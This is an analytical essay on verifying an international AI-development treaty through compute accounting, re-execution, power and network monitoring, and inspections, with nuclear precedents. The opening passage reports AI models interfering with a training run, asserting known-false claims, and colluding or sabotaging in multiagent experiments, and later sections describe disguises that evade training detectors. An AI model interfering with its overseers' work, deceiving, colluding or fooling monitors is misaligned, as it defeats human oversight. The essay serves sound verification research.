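The owner can retrain the model until it no longer reports anything. Ansari finds that such retraining removes a model's built-in safeguards, though outside controls can survive. The owner also writes the model's instructions, and could claim in them that inspectors had approved the work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Finally, the owner controls the model's messages. In the second Fermat run, the agents had no internet access, and everything they sent passed through the experiment's gateway. This is sensible protection against agents that misbehave,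 but it could also block a report.

If an agent objects, the owner can discard the session and start again with an agent that has no memory of the objection, which a company can't do with a human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the training run in 13 of 20 attempts. At that rate, an owner would need about three attempts on average to get one in which the experiment went ahead.

Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to behave alike, so a thousand agents are not equivalent to a thousand independent witnesses. If they were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, at least one report would be almost certain. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of agents. Each agent may see only its own small task, and a dishonest owner would have no reason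 to give any of them the treaty's rules or the declared figures.

Keeping the model outside the company's control would remove several of these weaknesses. Both sides could approve a model and record the hash of its weights, so that any retraining could be detected. They could run the model in a data centre that both trusted, write its reporting instructions jointly, and give it the rules and the company's declaration. Its reports would go directly to the verifying party, and its logs to storage that the company couldn't alter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes security strong enough to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors could then monitor closely.

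The company would have to let outsiders keep a detailed record of its research, and it could still give only its lawful projects to the monitored agents and run the forbidden ones with unmonitored agents. The unmonitored agents would have no trustworthy log or reporting channel, but their owner would still have to account for the chips and electricity they used.

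## Checking declared computing against what the chips did

A chip that is training a forbidden model can't do declared work at the same time, whether a person or an AI agent started the job. Compute accounting relies on this, so it doesn't need an employee to report anything. Inspectors calculate how much computing a set of chips could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

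### From a count of chips to an unexplained remainder

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre. Inspectors first count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could begin immediately if states let the inspectors in.

Next, the inspectors estimate what the chips could have done in 30 days. An H100 can theoretically perform 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of the theoretical speed that a job achieves is called its utilisation. At 40 percent, the data centre's capacity for the month is

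10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The inspectors subtract the declared work they have confirmed from this figure and compare the remainder with the draft treaty's limit. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy the whole data centre for just under three days, less than a tenth of the month, so the inspectors have to confirm more than 90 percent of the capacity to rule out a single forbidden run. In a data centre ten times larger, the same run would take about seven hours, and they would have to confirm more than 99 percent.

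Inspectors also have to add up unexplained computing from month to month, because a developer can stop training and resume it later from a checkpoint. A data centre with 5 percent of its capacity unexplained each month would have had room for a forbidden run after two months.

Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they have to estimate utilisation. Suppose the developer declares 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP of genuine work and says its software can't use the chips any better. If the chips could have done more, the developer could have used the difference for undeclared work.

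| Utilisation the chips could have reached | Capacity over 30 days | Unexplained FLOP | Forbidden runs it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | None | 0 |
| 44% | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 |

Underestimating the chips' utilization by four percentage points is enough to hide a forbidden run. If inspectors instead assume 40 percent and the chips only reached 36, about 10²⁴ FLOP will seem to be missing, which would make an honest developer look suspicious.

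Real utilisation varies by much more than four points. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, ran the same model design on H100s with two sets of software. Ordinary software reached about 40 percent utilisation on one eight-chip machine and 27 percent on six machines. Their software, written so that outsiders could check every step, reached about 5 percent. A developer that reports slow software may be telling the truth, or it may have a faster version. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster as an unsolved problem.

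Inspectors could avoid some of the difficulty by counting chip-hours instead of FLOP. They would run the declared code on their own chips and measure how many chip-hours it needs. The data centre in the example has 7.2 million chip-hours in the month, and a forbidden run at 40 percent utilisation would need about 702,000 of them. But inspectors can't assume that a hidden run would be as slow as the declared ones. In an 8-bit number format, at the speed the draft treaty assumes, the forbidden run would need only about 278,000 chip-hours, or the whole data centre running for 28 hours.

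### Running part of the work again

A dishonest developer could try to account for the missing time by declaring work that never took place. Re-execution is the main check against this. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide each run into segments, and gives inspectors a hash of every checkpoint. The inspectors choose some segments at random. For each, they load the starting checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the ending checkpoint.

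The developer has to hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, ensures this by basing its random choice on a number that doesn't exist until the hashes are on record. The scientist can then delete the checkpoints that weren't chosen, which saves a great deal of storage but means no one can examine them later.

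Suppose the month's declared work consists of 3,000 segments of about 14 minutes each. To cover a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to invent nearly a tenth of them, or about 300. If inspectors check each segment with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that they miss all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. Checking 2 percent of the segments would reduce it to 0.2 percent. Spreading the invention over a year wouldn't help the developer, because it would still need 300 false segments and the inspectors would still check each one at the same rate. A smaller lie is safer, though. With 30 false segments, the developer would escape 74 percent of the time.

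The same formula gives the chance that every witness stays silent, but it is more dependable here because inspectors set the probability and can make the draws independent.

Checking one percent of the work of 10,000 chips takes 100 chips, so a trusted cluster of 100 H100s could keep up with the whole data centre. It would spend about a day on each segment, and the model would have to fit in its memory.

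Even without cheating, a re-run may not match the original computation exactly. Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give slightly different results if it schedules the work differently, and that these differences can build up over a training run into noticeably different weights.

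One solution is to allow a margin between the weights the re-run produces and the declared weights. *SciCheck* measures this gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The gap should come only from rounding error if the developer did the work honestly, and should be much larger if the developer never computed the segment.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the margin. Their software fixes the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the order of the data, so that an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor and an Apple computer produce identical results. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single machine. They argue that approximate checks could miss a few malicious training examples planted in the data. That matters less to an inspector who wants to know whether three days of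 work took place. Exact matching also made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. The run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little for the draft treaty to require a report.

A developer won't give its weights, code and data to a rival state for these checks. The usual proposal is a cluster that both sides have inspected and guard together, and that releases only the result of the comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such infrastructure "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but think that with a serious effort states could do so within a few years, by combining a mutually verified data centre with special-purpose hardware in the monitored ones.

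A successful re-run shows that the declared calculation produces the declared result, but it doesn't show that the chips spent the declared time on it. A developer that knows a faster way to get the same result, or already has it from another project, can use the time saved for other work. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem. Until such tests exist, inspectors also need evidence of what the chips were doing at the time.

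### Records kept by the chips

Security features inside a chip could provide the most detailed evidence, since they could log which code ran or count the operations directly. H100s already have counters for FLOP and memory traffic. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and as Ansari notes, they are accessible through the chip's control software, which makes them weak evidence against an owner who wants to deceive.

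Engineers have proposed sturdier designs. One would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip to count down a licensed allowance of operations, taking up less than 1 percent of the chip's area. Another would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made this hardware. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if companies started now, a treaty would have to do without these chips until about mid-2032.

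Existing chips can reveal quite a lot if nobody tampers with their readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They trained a classifier to separate AI training from inference and other work. Over five rounds, they disguised AI training in new ways and improved the classifier in response. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they held out each family of disguises in turn and trained the classifier only on the others.

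The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguises. It also wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the other runs as training. The method requires hardware that stops the owner from switching off or faking the measurements, and that hardware isn't available yet.

### Recording traffic on the network

Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifying party. The verifying party could later pick any hash and require the developer to give the matching data to a trusted facility, which would check whether the declared work produced it.

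Much of the design addresses the two sides' distrust of each other. Passive optical splitters let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the other side. Another part of the device rewrites message timing and spare header fields, where a developer could otherwise hide information. As a result, neither side has to rely on a processor built by the other.

Sampling works well here too. If a developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would expose it with 96 percent probability, however much traffic there was. But a tap at the boundary records only what enters and leaves, so forbidden training could still take place inside, though the device would make it hard to get the finished model out. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other cable or radio link. So far the device is only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration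 version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Inspectors could also restrict the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger data flow needed to train across many groups. This requires only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But it suits a treaty with a high limit better than it suits the draft, because a single group of 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months at the speed the draft assumes.

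### Detecting training from its power use

Power sensors have a clear advantage over the chips' own records because the verifying party can own the sensors, clamp them to a cable and seal them. Training also draws power in a recognisable rhythm. In a large run, the chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. On a single chip, power dips briefly when the optimiser updates the weights.

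In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and another 680 of training disguised in four ways. The most effective disguise mixed small updates to a few added weights into ordinary inference. A rule that looked specifically for the optimiser's dip in current detected most of the training disguised this way.

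Classifiers of this kind have to learn what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead records the permitted work first, then raises an alarm at anything different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for every chip in the 10,000-chip data centre, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

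The monitor's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted activity. When the recordings left out a permitted activity, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously during that activity, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. When the recordings secretly contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training later without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording. They could also test the monitor afterwards with known training, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

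Putting a meter on the power supply to a whole building would be much simpler than fitting a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and wrote software to track the rhythm of training as it drifts. They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The strongest hid it in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations but rarely for a whole day.

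| Study | Where it measured | Result without disguise | Result on the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy, with some disguised runs included | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cable of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Supply cable of one chip, compared with recordings | 100% of training detected | At least 99.9% |
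| Kimpson and colleagues | Whole data centre, simulated | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected in a day |

These results are encouraging for a young field, but the high figures in the last column need caution. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did worse on a new disguise than on a new model, and a state preparing a violation would keep its best disguise secret. Kimpson's monitor avoids that weakness, but it was tested on one chip running a model with 168 million weights, and nobody tuned a disguise to defeat it. No one has yet tested the building-level method on a real data centre. That method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

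Disguising a training run uses more chip time, which makes the run harder to hide from this accounting. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The strongest disguise in the building-level study didn't slow the chips, but in small training experiments it required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same loss. If that held at a larger scale, a hidden model worth 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training would need 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take up 19 to 36 percent of the month in the example, instead of a tenth.

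### Why a power meter is a poor counter

Inspectors would also like to use a power meter to work out how much computing the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power draw constrains the amount only weakly, because operations don't all use the same energy. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending largely on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 trillionths. Inspectors who don't know how much energy the declared work used have to allow for the highest figure. If it used the lowest, the difference could power about two hidden 8-bit operations for each declared one.

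Hidden work also has to fit into whatever time the chips have left. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of their peak capacity, and the hidden operations run γ times as fast as the declared ones, the hidden work can be at most

(1 − *h*) × γ

of that capacity. The true ceiling is whichever is lower, the limit set by energy or the limit set by time. In the worst case *h* is 0.42 and γ is 2, which gives 1.16. The meter then can't exclude more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in the declared format if it had done nothing else all month.

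That ceiling assumes every variable has its most favourable value at once, so perhaps no real schedule can reach it. But in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work might have.

Re-executing the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the ceiling from about 1 to 0.34, but only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, which they have no practical way of measuring yet. With every restriction in the study, including an assumption about what kind of model the hidden work involves, the ceiling falls to 0.059.

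Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and give no figure for a data centre. Even if 0.059 applied to the 10,000 H100s in the example, 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month could still go undetected, more than one forbidden run would use. Power meters would be more useful to inspectors for detecting training than for measuring its size.

### What accounting settles for each breach

Accounting works best against understated computing. If the company declared 3 × 10²³ FLOP but used 9 × 10²³, the missing 6 × 10²³ would fill almost 60 percent of a month in a data centre with 1,000 H100s. The executives would have to explain that time with other work that passed re-execution, however few people had seen the declaration before it reached the inspectors. In the 10,000-chip data centre, the same amount of computing would fill only 6 percent of the month, so inspectors would catch the lie only if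 the errors in their accounting were smaller than that.

Divided runs can pass every one of these checks, because the declarations are true and no chip time is missing. Accounting helps only if inspectors add up the confirmed FLOP by model lineage. It then helps a good deal, because a company that leaves a run out of the lineage has to explain the chip time some other way. Inspectors should also re-run the first segment of every run, instead of only when it is randomly selected. Re-running it shows whether training began from random weights, as a declaration of a new model implies, or from an existing model.

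If a developer uses a new method to get a better model from an honestly declared amount of computing, accounting won't find anything, because all the chip time is explained and all the figures are true. The code the developer submits for re-execution contains the new method, but someone would have to review the code to find it.

Training by AI agents uses chips like any other training, so a large run is no easier to hide when no human is present. Small experiments are easier to hide. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the capacity in the example, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for about 700 experiments of the size that Jaffe and Sherburn gave their models. Accounting can therefore enforce a limit on large training runs much better than it can enforce a ban on research.

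### Chips that nobody has declared

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden facility could be. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, software for recognising data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

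The cooling units for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

| H100s in a hidden facility | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Good, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
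| 1,000 | 29 days | Poor |
| 100 | Almost 10 months | Very poor |

The estimates for the two larger sizes are less reassuring than the expectation in the draft treaty that intelligence services would find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 if a state actively hides it. They acknowledge that the satellite figure is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

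Ownership records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that no one has looked into. But a state with about 10,000 of them could complete a forbidden training run in about three days, if they were as fast as H100s.

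Unlike the other breaches, a large hidden facility has many possible witnesses, so rewards for reporting it might work. They would probably help less with a container of 100 chips, because it needs hardly any people.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Only a few companies make the essential components, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. New chips could also confirm their location by replying to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. However, an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply. Neither method would locate the millions of chips that companies sold before tracking began.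 States would have to find those through declarations, sales records and inspections when the treaty took effect.

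## Acting on a discrepancy when nobody has come forward

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, its first list of nuclear material. The list included plutonium that North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single round of work in 1990. The agency came to doubt this account through laboratory analysis, not through an informant. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the same work, and by July the results contradicted the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

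The analysis worked because plutonium changes in ways its owner can't easily reverse. It comes in several forms, called isotopes, and the heavier ones build up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so the mix in a sample indicates how long the fuel was there. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Separating plutonium from fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample indicates when the separation took place. The americium in the North Korean samples pointed to separation in 1989 and 1991 as well as 1990.

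The samples couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had left out. The agency said only that there might be "grams or kilograms" more, a range that runs from enough for a laboratory experiment to enough for a bomb. Samples of other waste might have narrowed the range, and the agency had reason to think two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre held such waste. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one of them, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. Later information indicated it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let inspectors return and take samples, saying the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party.

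In January 1993 the IAEA warned that it might use its power to carry out special inspections, which go beyond routine inspections, and on 9 February it formally requested access to both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although nobody had proved that the extra plutonium existed, on 1 April the agency's board declared North Korea in breach of its obligations for denying access and reported the case to the UN Security Council.

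That ruling didn't get inspectors into the buildings. The IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites, without success. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but by December the IAEA had not inspected anything there for three months, and its director general reported that safeguards had deteriorated further. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the fuel's history. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had spotted the problem within three months of receiving the declaration, but other governments couldn't make North Korea explain it.

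An AI treaty could at least copy the legal basis of the 1993 ruling. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The accusing state then has to prove only the refusal, not what inspectors would have found.

### Missing plutonium and missing computing

Nuclear inspectors also keep accounts. For each part of a plant, over each period, they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

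MUF = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured nuclear material is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

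At a large plant, the tolerated error can be many times a significant quantity. The agency assumes that a plant separating plutonium will have a typical error of about 1 percent of the material passing through. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To keep an honest operator from setting off the alarm more than 5 percent of the time, inspectors would have to ignore any gap below about 130 kilograms. They therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Compute accounting has the same weakness, since a forbidden run can be smaller than the error in a large data centre's accounts.

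Large gaps can also have innocent explanations. In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kilograms of plutonium, more than 25 significant quantities, were unaccounted for after 25 years of work at its Tokai plant. Officials attributed most of this to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed, and to overestimates of how much the fuel had contained.

Like plutonium, an hour of chip time used for one job is no longer available for another. But a company can copy a finished model's weights and still have the original, so no account of its files would show a loss. Weights also don't decay, so nobody can date a model by measuring it, and the owner can change the date on the file. Baker and colleagues rate the physical footprint of data and algorithms as small, and that of computing as relatively large.

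No instrument comparable to those used to verify other treaties can determine from a file of weights whether a model was trained lawfully. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Inspectors could tell the two apart with neutron detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

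North Korea separated plutonium before its inspection agreement took effect, but isotopes in the samples still revealed it. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the faint trace that the order of the training data leaves in its memory. This trace can help show which model came from which, but not when a model was trained or how much computing it used. Meter readings and dated hashes can show both, but only if someone starts collecting them before the breach, so inspectors would have much less evidence about a model trained before the meters were installed.

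### How much one flag proves

Suppose an AI treaty's technical body receives 200 declarations a year, of which one is false. Its test catches 90 percent of false declarations and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. That would be a very good test, given the errors in capability evaluations and compute accounting. On average it flags 0.9 false declarations a year and about 10 of the 199 true ones, or roughly 11 in total. The chance that a flagged declaration is false is therefore

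0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. An official who treated every flag as proof would accuse eleven honest declarers for each dishonest one.

| False declarations among 200 | True ones wrongly flagged | Declarations flagged | Chance that a flagged one is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11 | 8% |
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 5% | 19 | 49% |
| 50 | 5% | 53 | 86% |

The chance that a flagged discrepancy is a real violation depends heavily on how common cheating was beforehand, which no test can measure. A government that thinks its rival lies in a quarter of its declarations will take a flag as near proof, while the rival, knowing that it rarely lies, will see a probable mistake. The two can end up in a crisis even if both calculate the odds correctly.

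More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the declaration, the chance that the declaration is false rises from 8 to 62 percent. But two tests often share a weakness. If a developer's software is unusually slow, a test that overestimates its speed will wrongly suggest that chip time is missing, and a second test that also overestimates it will repeat the error.

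Several weak flags across a state's declarations can also justify an investigation that no single flag would. A state that makes 100 honest declarations a year should expect about five false alarms. If the errors are independent, it would get twelve or more less than once every 200 years. But inspectors would first have to rule out some harmless peculiarity that sets off the test every time.

### Asking for an explanation

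Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the response to a discrepancy starts with a formal query. The state that receives it has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Many discrepancies would be resolved at this stage, because the developer had counted a restarted run differently or entered a figure in the wrong units.

A detailed answer gives inspectors more to check, even if the state is lying. If executives say a failed experiment used the missing chip time, their logs, checkpoints and power readings have to match that account. North Korea's explanations never accounted for its samples, and each unsuccessful exchange strengthened the case for a special inspection. The answers are most useful when experts from both sides meet regularly and can discuss an anomaly before ministers get involved. Baker and colleagues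 note that studies of earlier arms control have recommended permanent commissions for this purpose.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can concentrate their ordinary checks on the suspicious site. In the earlier example, a developer that invented 30 segments of declared work had a 74 percent chance of escaping a 1 percent check. If a flag led inspectors to re-run 10 percent, the developer's chance of escape would fall to about 4 percent. Inspectors would not need an informant, but they would need the developer to have kept the checkpoints, and they would need much more trusted computing. A cluster of 100 chips that keeps up with a 1 percent check would take ten months to re-run 10 percent of one month's work.

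Baker and colleagues also consider letting more people see the declared code and data, starting with the developer's own staff and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors. In extreme cases, the verifying party could demand that chips stay off during the investigation. At $2 an hour per chip, switching off 10,000 H100s for five days would cost $2.4 million, which the parties to a treaty could afford even if most pauses turned out to be unnecessary. Switching off a whole country's AI services would be much harder to justify. Under the draft, states must power down chips whenever the technical body can't be confident of their use, but any member of the executive council can veto the body's decisions.

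### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can work even if nobody wants to confess. Inspectors investigating a discrepancy can ask several people separately about narrow facts, such as how long a job ran or how often it restarted, and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a group that has agreed to lie may struggle to do so convincingly. The few executives behind a false declaration will have prepared, so inspectors would do better to start with the engineers and finance staff around them, who know the true figures and may see no reason to hide them.

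The draft allows both the United States and China to interview researchers, but the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That oversight would let an official from the suspected state hear the answers. And if AI agents did the work, there may be hardly anyone to interview.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect's permission, and they are well suited to uncovering a secret shared by a few leaders, because those leaders still have to talk to each other. An intercepted message about which figure to declare could prove intent, which no power meter can do. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two list cyber or signals intelligence as a way of finding hidden chips, while six include challenge inspections. The draft treaty addresses this indirectly by forbidding states to interfere with each other's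 "national technical means", which it defines to include satellites, intercepted signals and cyber capabilities.

National intelligence agencies would do most of the spying. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them, and that states would be reluctant to give an international body its own spies. Smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency that passes on an intercept may lose its source, and the accused government can call the evidence a forgery. North Korea made an early version of this objection when it complained about the IAEA's use of third-party information. The IAEA was able to reply that its own samples had raised the doubts first. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to include measurements that don't come from any one state.

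Governments also misread what they intercept. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons stockpiles, but the stockpiles did not exist. The American government had already been nearly certain that they did, so it read ambiguous conversations as confirmation.

### Who could order an inspection

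A challenge inspection is the most direct way to test a suspicion about a particular building. Under the draft, any party can request one if it has credible information. Once the executive council approves, the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime other parties may watch the site, and officials may search anyone who leaves. Inspections in any one party's territory can't exceed 20 a year unless the council changes the limit.

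Twenty would be enough to follow up all eleven flags in the base-rate example, even if they all came from one country. It would be far too few to search for hidden clusters without a lead, because 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

The voting rule is a much bigger obstacle than the number. The council, at first just the United States and China, approves inspections by consensus, and the draft has no rule requiring an accused member to stand aside. So China could block an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could block an inspection of an American one. The accused state also has to approve the inspectors. The council decides by consensus whether a violation has occurred, so an accused member could block that decision too. The procedure would work well against a third country that both powers distrusted, but the United States and China have the most chips.

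Each power would still have some way to respond alone. Because both must approve each monitored training run, either could refuse to approve the other's next run until the other explained the discrepancy. Nobody could veto this refusal, and it would hurt the accused state's lawful developers, though it would put no direct pressure on a secret project.

At the other extreme, the draft permits "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, against a state that seems to be developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and the council reviews them only afterwards. A state could therefore veto an inspection that might have cleared it, leaving its rival to decide whether to attack on an unverified suspicion. The draft makes inspection harder than either alternative, when it should be easier.

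### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better veto rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Yet no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, have practised such inspections, and in August 2001 the OPCW announced the end of a trial inspection in the United States.

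The possibility of a challenge inspection didn't deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, though it may deter other states. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have asked for an inspection after the attack in Douma in April 2018. The coalition instead launched airstrikes a week later. Governments set up special missions outside the challenge procedure for the investigations that did take place in Syria.

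A government that requests a challenge inspection is making a public accusation. It may have to reveal intelligence and can expect a counter-accusation. It also looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, which would usually happen if the flag behind the request had an 8 percent chance of being right. Removing the veto from the draft AI treaty would be worthwhile, but because of these risks it might not lead to a single inspection.

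The draft also could not simply copy the chemical rule, because if the accused member of a two-member council had to stand aside, only the accuser would vote. Each power would in effect have a right to inspect the other, up to the annual limit. That may be the best arrangement anyway. The New START nuclear treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each at declared bases, without having to state a suspicion. If states used their whole allowance every year and chose some of the sites at random, a visit would no longer amount to an accusation.

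### More assurance, more exposure

The more inspectors see, the more secrets they can take home. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this old arms control problem would reinforce itself in an AI treaty. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about whether the government is complying. The treaty's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of spying.

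Daley's main example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than seismologists' figures. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban later pointed to a real technique for muffling explosions in large caverns and stressed how well it might work. Supporters stressed that it would be hard to carry out unnoticed.

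Better technology would not necessarily break the cycle, because a government may offer less data as analysis improves. Software that detects a forbidden run in power and network data could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a war. The government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records in ten years. Harack and colleagues count the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges for AI verification, along with the uneven burden of proof when a state has to show that it has not done something.

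*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from AI Frontiers, is far more optimistic. It describes a system in which inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, examine the hardware and direct AI agents to search company records, and it predicts that unapproved training runs would become extremely difficult to hide. With that much access, this is probably true of large runs at known sites, but the article assumes that governments will grant the access, and Daley expects them to refuse.

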